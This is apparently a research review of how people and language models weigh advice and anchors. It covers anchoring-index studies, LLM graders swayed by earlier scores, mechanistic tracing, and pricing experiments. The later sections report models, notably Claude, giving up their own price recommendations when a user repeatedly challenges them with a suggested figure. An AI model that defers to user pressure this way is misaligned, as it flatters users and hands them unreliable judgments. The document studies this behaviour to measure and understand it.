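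In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. In the second experiment, participants were told explicitly how well they and each adviser performed. They still gave their own judgments more weight than a Bayesian calculation supported, and they lost the most potential accuracy with the better advisers. This suggests that not knowing who is more accurate isn't the only reason people discount advice.

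The third explanation is anchoring. A judge's first estimate may pull the second toward it, as a number from a rigged wheel of fortune does. One way to test this is to stop people from forming a first estimate. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), participants used other people's opinions to estimate the calories in various foods. Those who couldn't see what the food was, and so couldn't form their own view first, were more accurate than those who could, even though they knew less. However, hiding the food removes a person's reasons along with their first estimate, so the experiment can't show which of the two causes people to discount advice.

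Anchoring also doesn't easily explain why the bias is so consistent for advice in particular. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that people who revise probabilities after getting new information sometimes cling to the base rate and sometimes neglect it, whereas people given someone else's opinion reliably lean toward their own.

People may also discount advice in the laboratory out of a habit that is sensible elsewhere. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants live in a world where trusting too much can do them serious harm. Their caution looks like an error in an experiment where the advisors are honest.

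None of these accounts explains all the results. The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that people use advice better when they have no estimate of their own to defend.

### What changes the weight

In the meta-analysis, the advisor's apparent quality was the only characteristic that still predicted the overall weight people gave to advice after controlling for the others. Participants' age and gender made no difference.

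How much people use advice depends on both their own confidence and the adviser's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to people's confidence in their own answers combined with low trust in the advice. Zonca and colleagues varied how confident their artificial advisers were and how well that confidence tracked accuracy. Participants adjusted to these differences, but they gave too much weight to their own confidence relative to the adviser's.

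People give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate, at least when they know the subject. In one of Yaniv's studies, the more accurate students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice that was typically 24 years from their own estimate and 0.17 to advice 94 years away. They still moved their estimates further in response to the more distant advice, by roughly 16 years compared with 8. Among the less accurate students, the weight did not decline steadily with distance.

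People take more advice on difficult questions, so two cultures can appear to differ in how they use advice when one group found the questions harder. In an earlier experiment by Mercier and colleagues, Japanese students followed advice more than French students did. Schultze and Chen note that the questions included the year Marilyn Monroe died, and that the Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate. Schultze and Chen's own task did not require such knowledge, and Chinese participants still took more advice than Germans, mainly because they more often averaged the advice with their own estimates.

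People also seem to give advice more weight when the stakes are higher. Harvey and Fischer's experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, perhaps to share responsibility for a serious mistake. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, studied a Norwegian television show in which contestants could win up to about $10,000 by answering questions such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours. Contestants could get advice from family or friends, celebrities, or the average viewer in their hometown. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.58, about twice Yaniv's figure.

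The money may not be why contestants gave advice extra weight. They chose when to ask for help, the questions were hard, and some of the advisors were relatives in the studio. Even with the extra weight on advice, contestants' estimates barely improved on average, and simply averaging their own estimates with the advice would hardly have helped either.

### Advisors who share information

Agreement between two forecasts means more when they rest on separate evidence, but earlier experiments found that people largely ignore this. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, suggest that one reason is that people can see the forecasts but usually can't see how much the evidence behind them overlaps.

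One set of studies tested whether people account for overlap in advisers' evidence when that overlap is hard to miss. Participants judged a tennis pair's chances after hearing from two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different one. In the first study, with 241 participants, the scouts gave identical forecasts. After hearing the second scout, participants moved toward certainty by an average of 0.38 points on a nine-point scale if the evidence was separate, and by 0.22 if it was the same. So people can take independence into account, but the difference was small even when the overlap was obvious, and on 57% of trials participants didn't move at all.

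Without feedback, people can judge an advisor's accuracy by how often the advisor agrees with answers they are confident in. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) reports that this works if the advisor's errors are independent of their own, but that correlated errors distort trust, because an advisor who makes the same mistakes as they do looks accurate. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that advice agreeing with a person's first opinion can make them more overconfident.

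People still underweight advice when it comes from several advisors. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007), judges gave the opinions they saw about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight, and heavily discounted those far from their own. If the judge and the advisors are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the total weight should be 0.67 for two opinions and 0.89 for eight.

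### When the advisor is an AI

Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025), in *Seeing Things Differently*, asked 275 people to estimate how many objects were in a jar. Participants then saw an advisor's estimate for the same jar and the angle the advisor had viewed it from. A view from above, for example, makes upright cylinders easy to count but hides the depth of a pile of spheres. People gave the advice more weight when the advisor had the better view, though still less than they should have.

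The experimenters told 200 participants that the advisor was human and 75 that it was an AI, but all the advice came from people. The first group gave the advice an average weight of 0.38 or 0.39, depending on the objects, and the second group gave it 0.46 to 0.49. Since both groups received the same kind of advice, the AI label itself seems to have raised the weight by almost 0.1.

In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer multiple-choice questions with advice from GPT-3.5, labeled as coming from either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". The label had no significant effect, but people may assume that both sources are good. The students gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved. They relied on it more when they were unfamiliar with the topic or when earlier advice had been accurate.

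People don't always discount advice from AI. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants who saw two AI recommendations gave about a third of the weight to their own initial forecast, as they would if they weighted all three estimates equally. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners gave a cancer-risk algorithm a weight of 0.54.

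People can prefer an advisor without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a person or a language model. They preferred the model's advice, but neither kind changed how much they gave compared with no advice.

### What carries over to models

A model usually reads the user's number before producing its own, so it is more like the participants who couldn't see the food than like a student with a date already on the screen. Without a first answer to anchor on, there is less reason to expect egocentric discounting. That could change if someone asks the model for its estimate before giving it the user's, because the conversation would then contain the model's number and reasons, but often not the user's reasons.

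Self-regard is also a less likely explanation when a model sticks to its own estimate than when a person does. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares 764 people with 800 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, all working in pairs. People who gave their partner less weight also tended to take more credit for successes than blame for failures. That link was less than half as strong among the agents.

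Training can push a model in the opposite direction, because models learn partly from the ratings of people who like agreement, whereas laboratory judges often earn a bonus for accuracy. The closest human parallel may be the experienced judges who took novices' advice because they didn't want to refuse help.

The difficulty with shared information applies to AI models too. People rarely account for the overlap, so there is no reason to assume that a model will check the source of the user's number without being prompted.

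The average weight people give advice in the laboratory, 0.39, isn't a good target for models. Laboratory advisors are often about as accurate as the people they advise, so 0.39 is usually too low there. But if a user's errors are twice as large as the model's and unrelated to them, giving the user's estimate a weight of 0.39 is barely more accurate than ignoring it.

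## Experiments with numbers that carry no information

Suppose someone tells a model that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks how many kilograms a pelican weighs. The slot machine has nothing to do with pelicans, so the model should ignore the 114. If its answers still rise, the cause is anchoring, because the number is neither evidence nor an opinion that the model could be trying to agree with.

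### The classic test on models

In the demonstration with the rigged wheel of fortune, people first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then they gave their own estimate. Psychologists usually summarise such results with the anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

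For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. It is closely related to the weight of advice. If a judge moves the same share of the way toward either anchor, the index equals that share, and the researcher can calculate it without a blind estimate. If the shares differ, the index is an average of the two, in which the anchor further from the blind estimate counts for more.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ran two versions of the test on eleven models. The first follows the two steps of the wheel experiment. The model reads a question, such as how many fjords Norway has, together with an anchor, such as 2,500, and may only reply "Higher" or "Lower". The researchers then repeat the question without the anchor in the same conversation, and the model gives a number. They ran each question 100 times with a high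 anchor and 100 times with a low one. The second version skips the comparison and puts an irrelevant statement, like the one about the slot machine, before the question. The researchers compare these answers with those the model gives without the statement.

A question counted as anchored by the comparison if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. It counted as anchored by an irrelevant statement if the statement changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average.

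| Model | Anchoring index after a comparison | Questions anchored by a comparison | Questions anchored by an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

People usually have an index between 0.4 and 0.6, so the last three models anchored less than people do. Two of those three, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, reason at length before they answer.

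These percentages don't show how often models anchor in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know. Both measures also ignore direction, so a model that consistently moved away from the anchor would count as anchored. A model whose answers vary a lot from run to run can easily reach the 20% threshold. That may be why irrelevant statements appeared to affect the two smallest models most, on 61% and 68% of questions.

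As with the question about Elvis's age, whoever asks the comparison question may have picked 2,500 because it is near the truth, whereas a slot machine's number is random. The two versions use different thresholds, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4o's drop from 37% to 13% is what we would expect if the model treated the comparison partly as a clue.

Anchors have much less effect when the model can already answer the question. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on the general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented ones. Naming the anchoring effect in the prompt did not reduce it. People, by contrast, move part of the way toward an anchor even when they know something about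 the subject.

It is hard to criticise a model for returning the anchor when the quantity is invented, since the model has no other number to go on. But this result makes an average index harder to interpret. If a model knew the answers to 60% of the questions and copied the anchor on the rest, its average index would be 0.4, even though it never moved 40% of the way to the anchor on any question.

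### The same number with two descriptions

A more informative design keeps the number fixed and changes its stated source. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tells models that a number came either from an unrelated random-number generator or from a reliable reference source. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor is the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang builds on a distinction in AnchorBench, a benchmark that Borjigin and colleagues published in August 2026. According to Jhang, AnchorBench separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them through different parts of the prompt.

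Jhang calculates the index from the logarithms of the estimates. For the random numbers, the small open model Qwen3 8B had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates after the high anchor were typically 2.15 times its estimates after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b the index was 0.04, so its estimates were typically only about 3% higher after the high anchor. Two newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also had low average indexes.

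In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew the answers to too many of the questions, so Jhang treated their anchoring results as descriptive only. This is a growing problem for tests that use facts, because a model that knows how many fjords Norway has can ignore the anchor even if it is bad at recognising irrelevant numbers. Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question yet, so an anchor might shift the same model's estimate much more.

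*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* and *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that suggested prices also shift some models' answers. But a proposed price may be a clue to an item's value.

### Old scores and new grades

Developers often use one model to grade the output of another. When a text goes through several drafts, the grader's prompt may contain the score of an earlier draft. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score changes the new grade.

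The researchers used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, including summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. Eight models graded each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the grader saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the second, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4. The text was identical in all three conditions. The earlier score carried no information about its quality, but the researchers didn't tell the graders that.

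The extra information lowered the average grades of seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. As a result, the share of grades at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1. Model size did not reliably predict how much the grades shifted. Among the three Llama models, the smallest model's grades shifted most, but the 8-billion-parameter model's showed no clear shift, and the 70-billion-parameter model's barely changed.

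If a grader averages its own view with the old score, a lower old score should lower the grade more. GPT-4.1's grades followed this pattern for one of the summaries. Its average grade was 4.25 without any extra information and 3.82 when it was given old scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Each additional point in the old score raised the new grade by 0.27. Giving the old score a weight of 0.27 would have lowered the grade by 0.47 points on average, close to the actual drop of 0.43.

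On one story, GPT-4.1 behaved differently. Its average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt said only that the story was a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt included an old score. The probability that the grade began with a 4 rose from 7% to nearly 100%, and changing the old score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response, in which the presence of an old score matters more than its size. But the first digit doesn't show whether the decimals followed the old score, and the prompt with the score also contained an attempt number. Separating these influences would require a control prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place.

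An earlier score is closer to advice than to a number from a slot machine, because a score below the pass mark implies that someone found the text inadequate. If the score were genuine, marking the text down a little could be reasonable. The experiment therefore shows that the earlier score affected the graders' judgments, but not that they reasoned badly from what they had read.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks marketing messages for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of those errors when it judged the messages without a label, but 11% when it saw the wrong label. The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly, so the researchers substituted false labels. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76% without a label to 68% with the false one. It switched to the false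 label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label.

None of the labels in this test was correct, so the results show the harm from GPT-4.1 relying on an earlier judgment but not the possible benefit. The original classifier chose correctly among three possible labels for about half the messages, so its real labels would have contained some information that a grader would have lost by ignoring them.

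### Evidence from inside the models

These experiments show that an anchor changes a model's answer, but not how it does so. To study the mechanism, researchers need the model's answer probabilities or internal activity, so they mostly study small open models.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) uses a model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so a researcher can calculate how likely each answer from 0% to 100% is without having the model write one. The average of these 101 answers, weighted by their probabilities, is the model's expected estimate. In six models, the largest of which was Llama 2 7B, this estimate was usually higher after the high anchor than after the low one, although the size of the difference varied considerably.

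Valencia-Clavijo then measures how much the anchor contributes to each answer's probability. The prompt has four parts: the sentence about the wheel, the anchor, the higher-or-lower question and the request for an estimate. Including or omitting each part gives 16 versions of the prompt. For each of the eight combinations of the other three parts, Valencia-Clavijo calculates how much adding the anchor changes the logarithm of an answer's probability. The average of these eight changes is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory of how much one player adds to a group. A value of 0.69 means that adding the anchor typically doubles the probability of that answer.

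Many of these prompts are broken, which limits what can be concluded from the values. Half of the eight comparisons lack the request for an estimate, and without the anchor the first sentence stops at "The roulette wheel landed on". The method also relates only the text of the prompt to the output, not the steps in between. The anchor's measured contribution didn't always change in the same direction as the estimates, so a shift in a model's answers doesn't reliably indicate a larger contribution from the anchor.

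Huang and colleagues use causal tracing to look at those intermediate steps. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer, every word or piece of a word has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use. Causal tracing compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher records the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher disrupts the information being studied, which changes the output.
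3. In the restoration run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one recorded activation, at one layer and one position in the text.

If the original output largely returns, the restored activation carries information that affects the answer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, activations at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. The activation at the model's own first reply hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it arises while the model is still processing the basic meaning of the text.

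Another possible explanation is that the anchor's own position stops mattering in the middle layers because the model has already passed the anchor's influence forward to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Restoring one activation at a time can also miss an effect that several activations carry together. And the evidence comes from one model and ten questions, all chosen because the model had anchored on them.

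Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, study the connections between a model's components. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and two anchors. In one example the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. The prompt begins with a slot machine that lands on one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of matching length replaces the number.

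The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, trained further to follow requests, raised its answers by 20% of the range between the options after high anchors and lowered them by 14% after low ones. On the question about days, shifts of that size would be about 7 and 5 days. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B shifted its answers by only 2% and 6%.

Owusu and colleagues trace the anchor's effect using the model's internal score for the correct option minus its score for the option that matches the anchor. The anchor makes this gap smaller. Measuring each connection's effect on the gap directly, by swapping its activation between the anchored and control runs, would take a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For each connection, it multiplies the difference in activation between the two runs by the gradient, which is how quickly the gap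 changes when that activation changes slightly.

This assumes that the model responds linearly, which can be wrong when the difference is large. The most accurate version averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. To check the ranking, the researchers keep the top-ranked connections as they were in the control run, replace everything else with activations from the anchored run, and measure how much of the lost gap returns. The rankings scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a summary scale where 1 means that even very small sets of connections restore the whole gap. Rankings of whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71, so the anchor's influence seems to depend more on particular connections between components than on a few biased components.

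Low and high anchors mostly took effect through the same routes. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and connections identified with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Instruction tuning changed the routes more than switching between low and high anchors did. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the original Qwen model restored 92% of its gap, but the top connections from the instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. A fix that works on one version of a model may therefore fail after further training.

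The important connections were in the middle and later layers of Qwen but in earlier layers of Llama. Huang and colleagues examined only a Llama model, so their finding that anchoring happens early may not apply to other model families.

Attribution patching explains the gap between two options, which is only part of the behaviour. The correlation between changes in this gap and the movement of the estimates ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The multiple-choice format also affects the results, because some models moved the wrong way when they had only two or three options.

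The main limitation for understanding how models treat users' estimates is that the control prompt contains no number. The routes that Owusu and colleagues found may be specific to irrelevant numbers, or the model may use them to read any number that comes before a question. Finding out would require a comparison with a prompt that contains a useful number. If the routes are the same, blocking them would make the model ignore good estimates as well as numbers from slot machines.

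### Why confidence is a poor guide

In an earlier study, Owusu and Feldman found that anchoring depends on post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and on confidence, meaning how strongly a model favours its current answer. According to a summary by Owusu and colleagues, confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

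Part of this may be arithmetic. Suppose an anchor always multiplies the odds of the matching answer by 2.7. If the model gave that answer a 1% chance without the anchor, the chance rises to 2.7%, and the model's preferred answer hardly changes. If the model was undecided and gave it a 30% chance, the chance rises to 54%, and the anchor becomes the preferred answer.

Post-training can change how a model responds to the same questions. In the multiple-choice test, instruction tuning made Qwen more susceptible to both low and high anchors. It made Llama more susceptible to low anchors but less susceptible to high ones.

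A model should give a meaningless number zero weight, however unsure the model is. It should give a user's estimate more weight when it is unsure, but only if it is less accurate when unsure. In the building permit example, suppose the model's typical error is 10 days on half the questions and 30 days on the other half. The user's typical error is 20 days throughout, and the model's and user's errors are unrelated. The best weights for the user's estimate are then 0.2 on the first half and 0.69 on the second.

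| How the model chooses the weight | Typical error of the revised estimate |
|---|---|
| Its confidence correctly separates the two halves | 13.4 days |
| It uses the best single weight, 0.56, on every question | 14.9 days |
| Its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy | 17.0 days |
| It is confident on exactly the wrong half | 19.9 days |

If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, using it to set the weight is worse than giving every estimate the same weight. The model keeps some of its worst estimates, where the user could have helped most, and moves away from some of its best ones. Developers therefore need to check a model's confidence against scored answers to the same kind of question before letting it determine how far the model moves toward a user's estimate.

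### Attempts to remove the effect

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the number. Researchers reported in 2024 that this doesn't reliably remove anchoring, and later results are mixed.

Kapetanovic and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 that earlier scores must not influence its judgment. With the warning, its grade for the summary no longer depended on how high the old score was, but the presence of an old score still lowered the grade by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. By the researchers' measure, the warning therefore failed. However, it also raised the blind grade, which GPT-4.1 gave when there was no old score, from 4.25 to 4.50. When there was an old score, GPT-4.1 gave 4.04 with the warning and 3.82 without it, so the warning brought the grade closer to the original blind grade of 4.25. Whether the warning helped depends on which blind grade the 4.04 should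 be compared with.

The same warning worked better on the marketing messages. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74% with or without a false label, although it still switched from a correct judgment to the false label on 7 of 163 messages.

Step-by-step reasoning also gives inconsistent results. When Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to analyse each grading criterion before scoring the summary, the drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points, and the grade followed the old score about twice as closely. On the marketing messages, this instruction reduced accuracy from 76% to 68% even when there was no false label.

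In Huang and colleagues' test, the models built to reason before answering anchored on the fewest questions. They were also among the most capable models tested, so their reasoning may not be the cause. The anchor appeared more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where the model anchored, but that doesn't show whether mentioning it caused the effect. DeepSeek-R1 also anchored in the grading experiment, where its grades dropped by 0.27 points.

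Huang and colleagues tried other remedies on two small models. In one, the model first sets out a standard for its answer and then uses that standard to reconsider the question. This reduced the share of anchored questions from 35% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B but left Qwen2.5 7B at about 40%. Giving Llama relevant background knowledge raised its share to 51%. Additional training on unanchored conversations reduced the share only slightly, from 35% to 33% for Llama and from 40% to 37% for Qwen.

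Jhang tested a remedy based on the wisdom of crowds. The model gives five estimates in one answer, with a weight for each, and the researcher takes the weighted average. For Qwen3 8B, this lowered the index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34. But for gpt-oss-120b, it raised the index from 0.04 to 0.20, so the gap between estimates after high and low anchors grew from about 3% to 17%. One possible explanation, which Jhang's experiment doesn't test, is that a model that already knows the answer has to invent alternatives and bases some of them on the anchor.

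Asking a model for several estimates can also make its answers less accurate when there is no anchor. In a later experiment, Jhang gave four models probability problems with exact solutions. The average error was 5.1 percentage points when the models gave one direct answer, 10.5 when they gave several weighted estimates, and 0.8 when they wrote out a short calculation.

The reliable solution is to keep the irrelevant number out of the prompt, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend where the workflow allows it. A programmer can easily delete an old score, but deleting a user's estimate to prevent anchoring would also discard whatever the user knows.

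### Why a user's estimate is a different case

A model shouldn't change its estimate in response to a number from a slot machine, but it should usually give a user's estimate some weight. The anchoring index can't show whether the model gave the user's estimate too much weight or too little.

Resisting a meaningless cue may also require a different ability from judging advice. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two options was better for someone. Several models' judgments shifted little when the prompt said that one option was a randomly chosen default, but shifted much more when an independent adviser who knew the person's circumstances recommended an option. The larger shift is sensible if the adviser is good, but it means that a model's small response to random labels doesn't predict how closely it will follow a person's advice.

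One could still try to subtract a model's response to a random number from its response to a user's estimate, as in the example with the meaningless 40. The two cases would need the same questions and the same distances between the number and the model's blind estimate, because both affect how far models move. Anchoring would also have to be equally strong in the two cases. A model may anchor less on a number labeled as random than on the same number presented as a user's opinion, and the subtraction would then understate the role of anchoring.

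Tests with random numbers also can't detect sycophancy, because a number from a slot machine doesn't express a view that the model could affirm. A model could ignore all such numbers and still move its estimate most of the way toward a user's careless guess.

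## Experiments with suggestions from named sources

People who consult a model often pass on a number from someone else. A shop owner asking for help with a price may mention that a manager or a consulting firm suggested $78. Such a suggestion may reflect real knowledge, unlike a number from a slot machine, so the model has some reason to move its estimate toward it, and to move further for some sources than for others.

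### One T-shirt and eight suggested prices

Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, tested this with a single product, a premium cotton T-shirt about to go on sale online. They collected more than 350,000 price recommendations from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The brief gave a cost of $12 per shirt, a target gross margin of at least 50 to 60%, and a cost of $25 to $40 to attract each customer. It also listed competitors' prices of $10 to $35 for fast fashion, $40 to $95 for premium basics (the new shirt's category), and $100 to $180 for luxury basics.

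Without any suggestion, Claude's 1,000 answers averaged $63.71 and GPT's averaged $56.97. In the main experiment, the prompt also included a price suggested by an intern, a colleague, the user's direct manager, an external consulting firm, McKinsey, "a previous analysis" or another language model. For each model, the eight suggested prices were its own typical price, four that were roughly 20% or 55% above or below it, and $10, $160 and $1,000. The researchers ran every combination of price and source 300 times.

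None of the seven sources was the user, so the experiment shows how the models treat advice that a user relays. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unreliable and barely changed with the suggestions. The two remaining models both respond to suggestions, so they can't show how common that behaviour is.

### How the weight changes with the price

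Cohen and Hage-Youssef report average shifts in price, not weights of advice. The weights in this table are a separate calculation from those averages.

| Suggestion to Claude | Average shift | Calculated weight | Suggestion to GPT | Average shift | Calculated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 0.02 | $10 | −$5.26 | 0.11 |
| $30 | −$4.35 | 0.13 | $26 | −$8.30 | 0.27 |
| $52 | −$5.38 | 0.46 | $47 | −$4.51 | 0.45 |
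| $78 | +$6.41 | 0.45 | $70 | +$11.42 | 0.88 |
| $100 | +$5.40 | 0.15 | $90 | +$17.76 | 0.54 |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 0.05 | $160 | +$12.74 | 0.12 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | below 0.01 | $1,000 | +$5.55 | below 0.01 |

Both models gave less weight to suggestions far from their own price, and beyond a certain point they also changed their price by fewer dollars. Claude's upward shift was largest at $78 and GPT's at $90. A judge should behave this way if sources occasionally make wild guesses, though people in advice experiments move further as the advice gets more distant.

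The brief gave the models another good reason to discount extreme suggestions, whoever made them. At $10, the company would lose $2 on every shirt before paying for any advertising. At $30, it would meet its target margin, but the $18 it made on each shirt wouldn't cover the cost of attracting a customer.

The table leaves out the suggestions that matched each model's typical price, $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT, because they are too close to the blind averages to calculate a meaningful weight. When GPT was given the $58 suggestion, its average rose by $3.55, to $60.52, which is past the suggestion. When the $58 came from an intern, the average rose to $63.04 and the share of answers at exactly $58 fell from 59% to 46%, so GPT seems to have moved away from the intern's number.

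Mentioning a suggestion can therefore raise GPT's price whatever the suggestion is, which inflates the weight at $70 and lowers it at $47. Starting the calculation from $60.52 instead of the blind average gives weights of 0.83 and 0.60, which roughly halves the difference between them.

### What the study can show without a true price

Nobody can tell whether these weights are too high or too low, because calculating the best weight requires a correct price to measure the errors against. The shirt had no sales history, and the brief supported a wide range of prices. Claude's blind answers typically fell within about $5 of their average, but that only shows that Claude was consistent.

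The right weight for McKinsey's suggestion of $78 depends on how McKinsey arrived at it, which the prompt doesn't specify. Even Claude's weight of 0.59 might be too low if McKinsey had surveyed customers first, but it might be too high if McKinsey had only seen the same brief, particularly if its analysts made the same mistakes as Claude. Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the models' movement confirmation bias, meaning a tendency to reinforce the assumptions in a prompt, but some movement would be reasonable.

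Cohen and Hage-Youssef also repeated part of the experiment with less informative briefs. One replaced exact costs and margins with ranges, and the other left out the target margin and the cost of attracting customers. GPT's weight on the suggestion of $47 rose from 0.45 to about 0.65 with either brief, and Claude's weight on $52 rose from 0.46 to about 0.52. These changes are in the right direction, because a judge who knows less should usually rely more on advice, provided the advisor hasn't lost the same information. The researchers instead present the fact that neither brief made the models more resistant to suggestions as a sign of how robust the bias is.

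An experiment can test whether a model is consistent even without a true price. A suggestion of $78 from McKinsey contains the same information whether the model reads it before or after giving its own price. If the model gives it very different weights in the two cases, at least one weight must be wrong.

### Suggestions that arrive after the model has answered

To test this, Cohen and Hage-Youssef had the model recommend a price before giving it a suggestion. They then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added the suggestion and its source. They used only conversations in which the model's first price differed from the suggestion.

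After one such challenge, Claude adopted exactly the suggested price in at least 97% of conversations when that price was one of the three closest to its own. GPT did so in 26 to 66%. The weights below again come from a separate calculation based on the study's averages.

| Model and suggestion | Weight when the suggestion came first | Weight after one challenge | Exact adoption when it came first | Exact adoption after one challenge |
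|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, $52 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 23.2% | 99.6% |
| Claude, $78 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude, $100 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.1% | 63.6% |
| Claude, $160 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT, $47 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT, $70 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 7.0% | 32.1% |
| GPT, $90 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT, $160 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models' prices substantially more than a suggestion in the first prompt does. This is clearly right for Claude. GPT adopted the exact suggested price more often after a challenge, but its average price moved much less. When GPT saw the $70 before answering, 85% of its recommendations were within $2 of it, though usually not exactly $70. After a challenge, GPT adopted the $70 about a third of the time and otherwise mostly kept its own price.

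Timing affected the two models in opposite ways. GPT gave the $70 suggestion about a third as much weight when its own price and reasons were already in the conversation, which is somewhat like how people behave in advice experiments. When Claude had already given a price, it abandoned that price almost every time.

The wording changed along with the timing, so the order of the messages may not be the whole cause. The suggestion in the first prompt began with "Please also note that", whereas the later message questioned the model's answer and introduced the other price with "In fact", so the user seems to believe that price. Separating the effects of timing and wording would require a later message that mentions the suggestion neutrally.

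When the challenge suggested $1,000, Claude's average stayed at $63.71 for every source. This suggests that the question alone was probably not enough to change Claude's answer, and that the suggested alternative apparently had to be one it could defend.

### What repeating the suggestion did

If the model didn't adopt the suggestion, it received up to four more messages asking whether it was really sure and repeating the same price and source. The reminders began with "As I mentioned before", which made it clear that they contained no new information. These messages are a cleaner test than the first challenge, because a model that had already taken the suggestion into account had little reason to change its estimate again.

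Claude's rate of exact adoption still rose, from 63.6% to 99.3% at $100 and from 12.6% to 83.4% at $160. GPT's rose from 32.1% to 68.1% at $70, but only from 0.8% to 10.7% at $90, and it stayed below 0.1% at $160. Persistence may indicate that the user is confident, but it is hard to see how that could justify Claude's change at $160.

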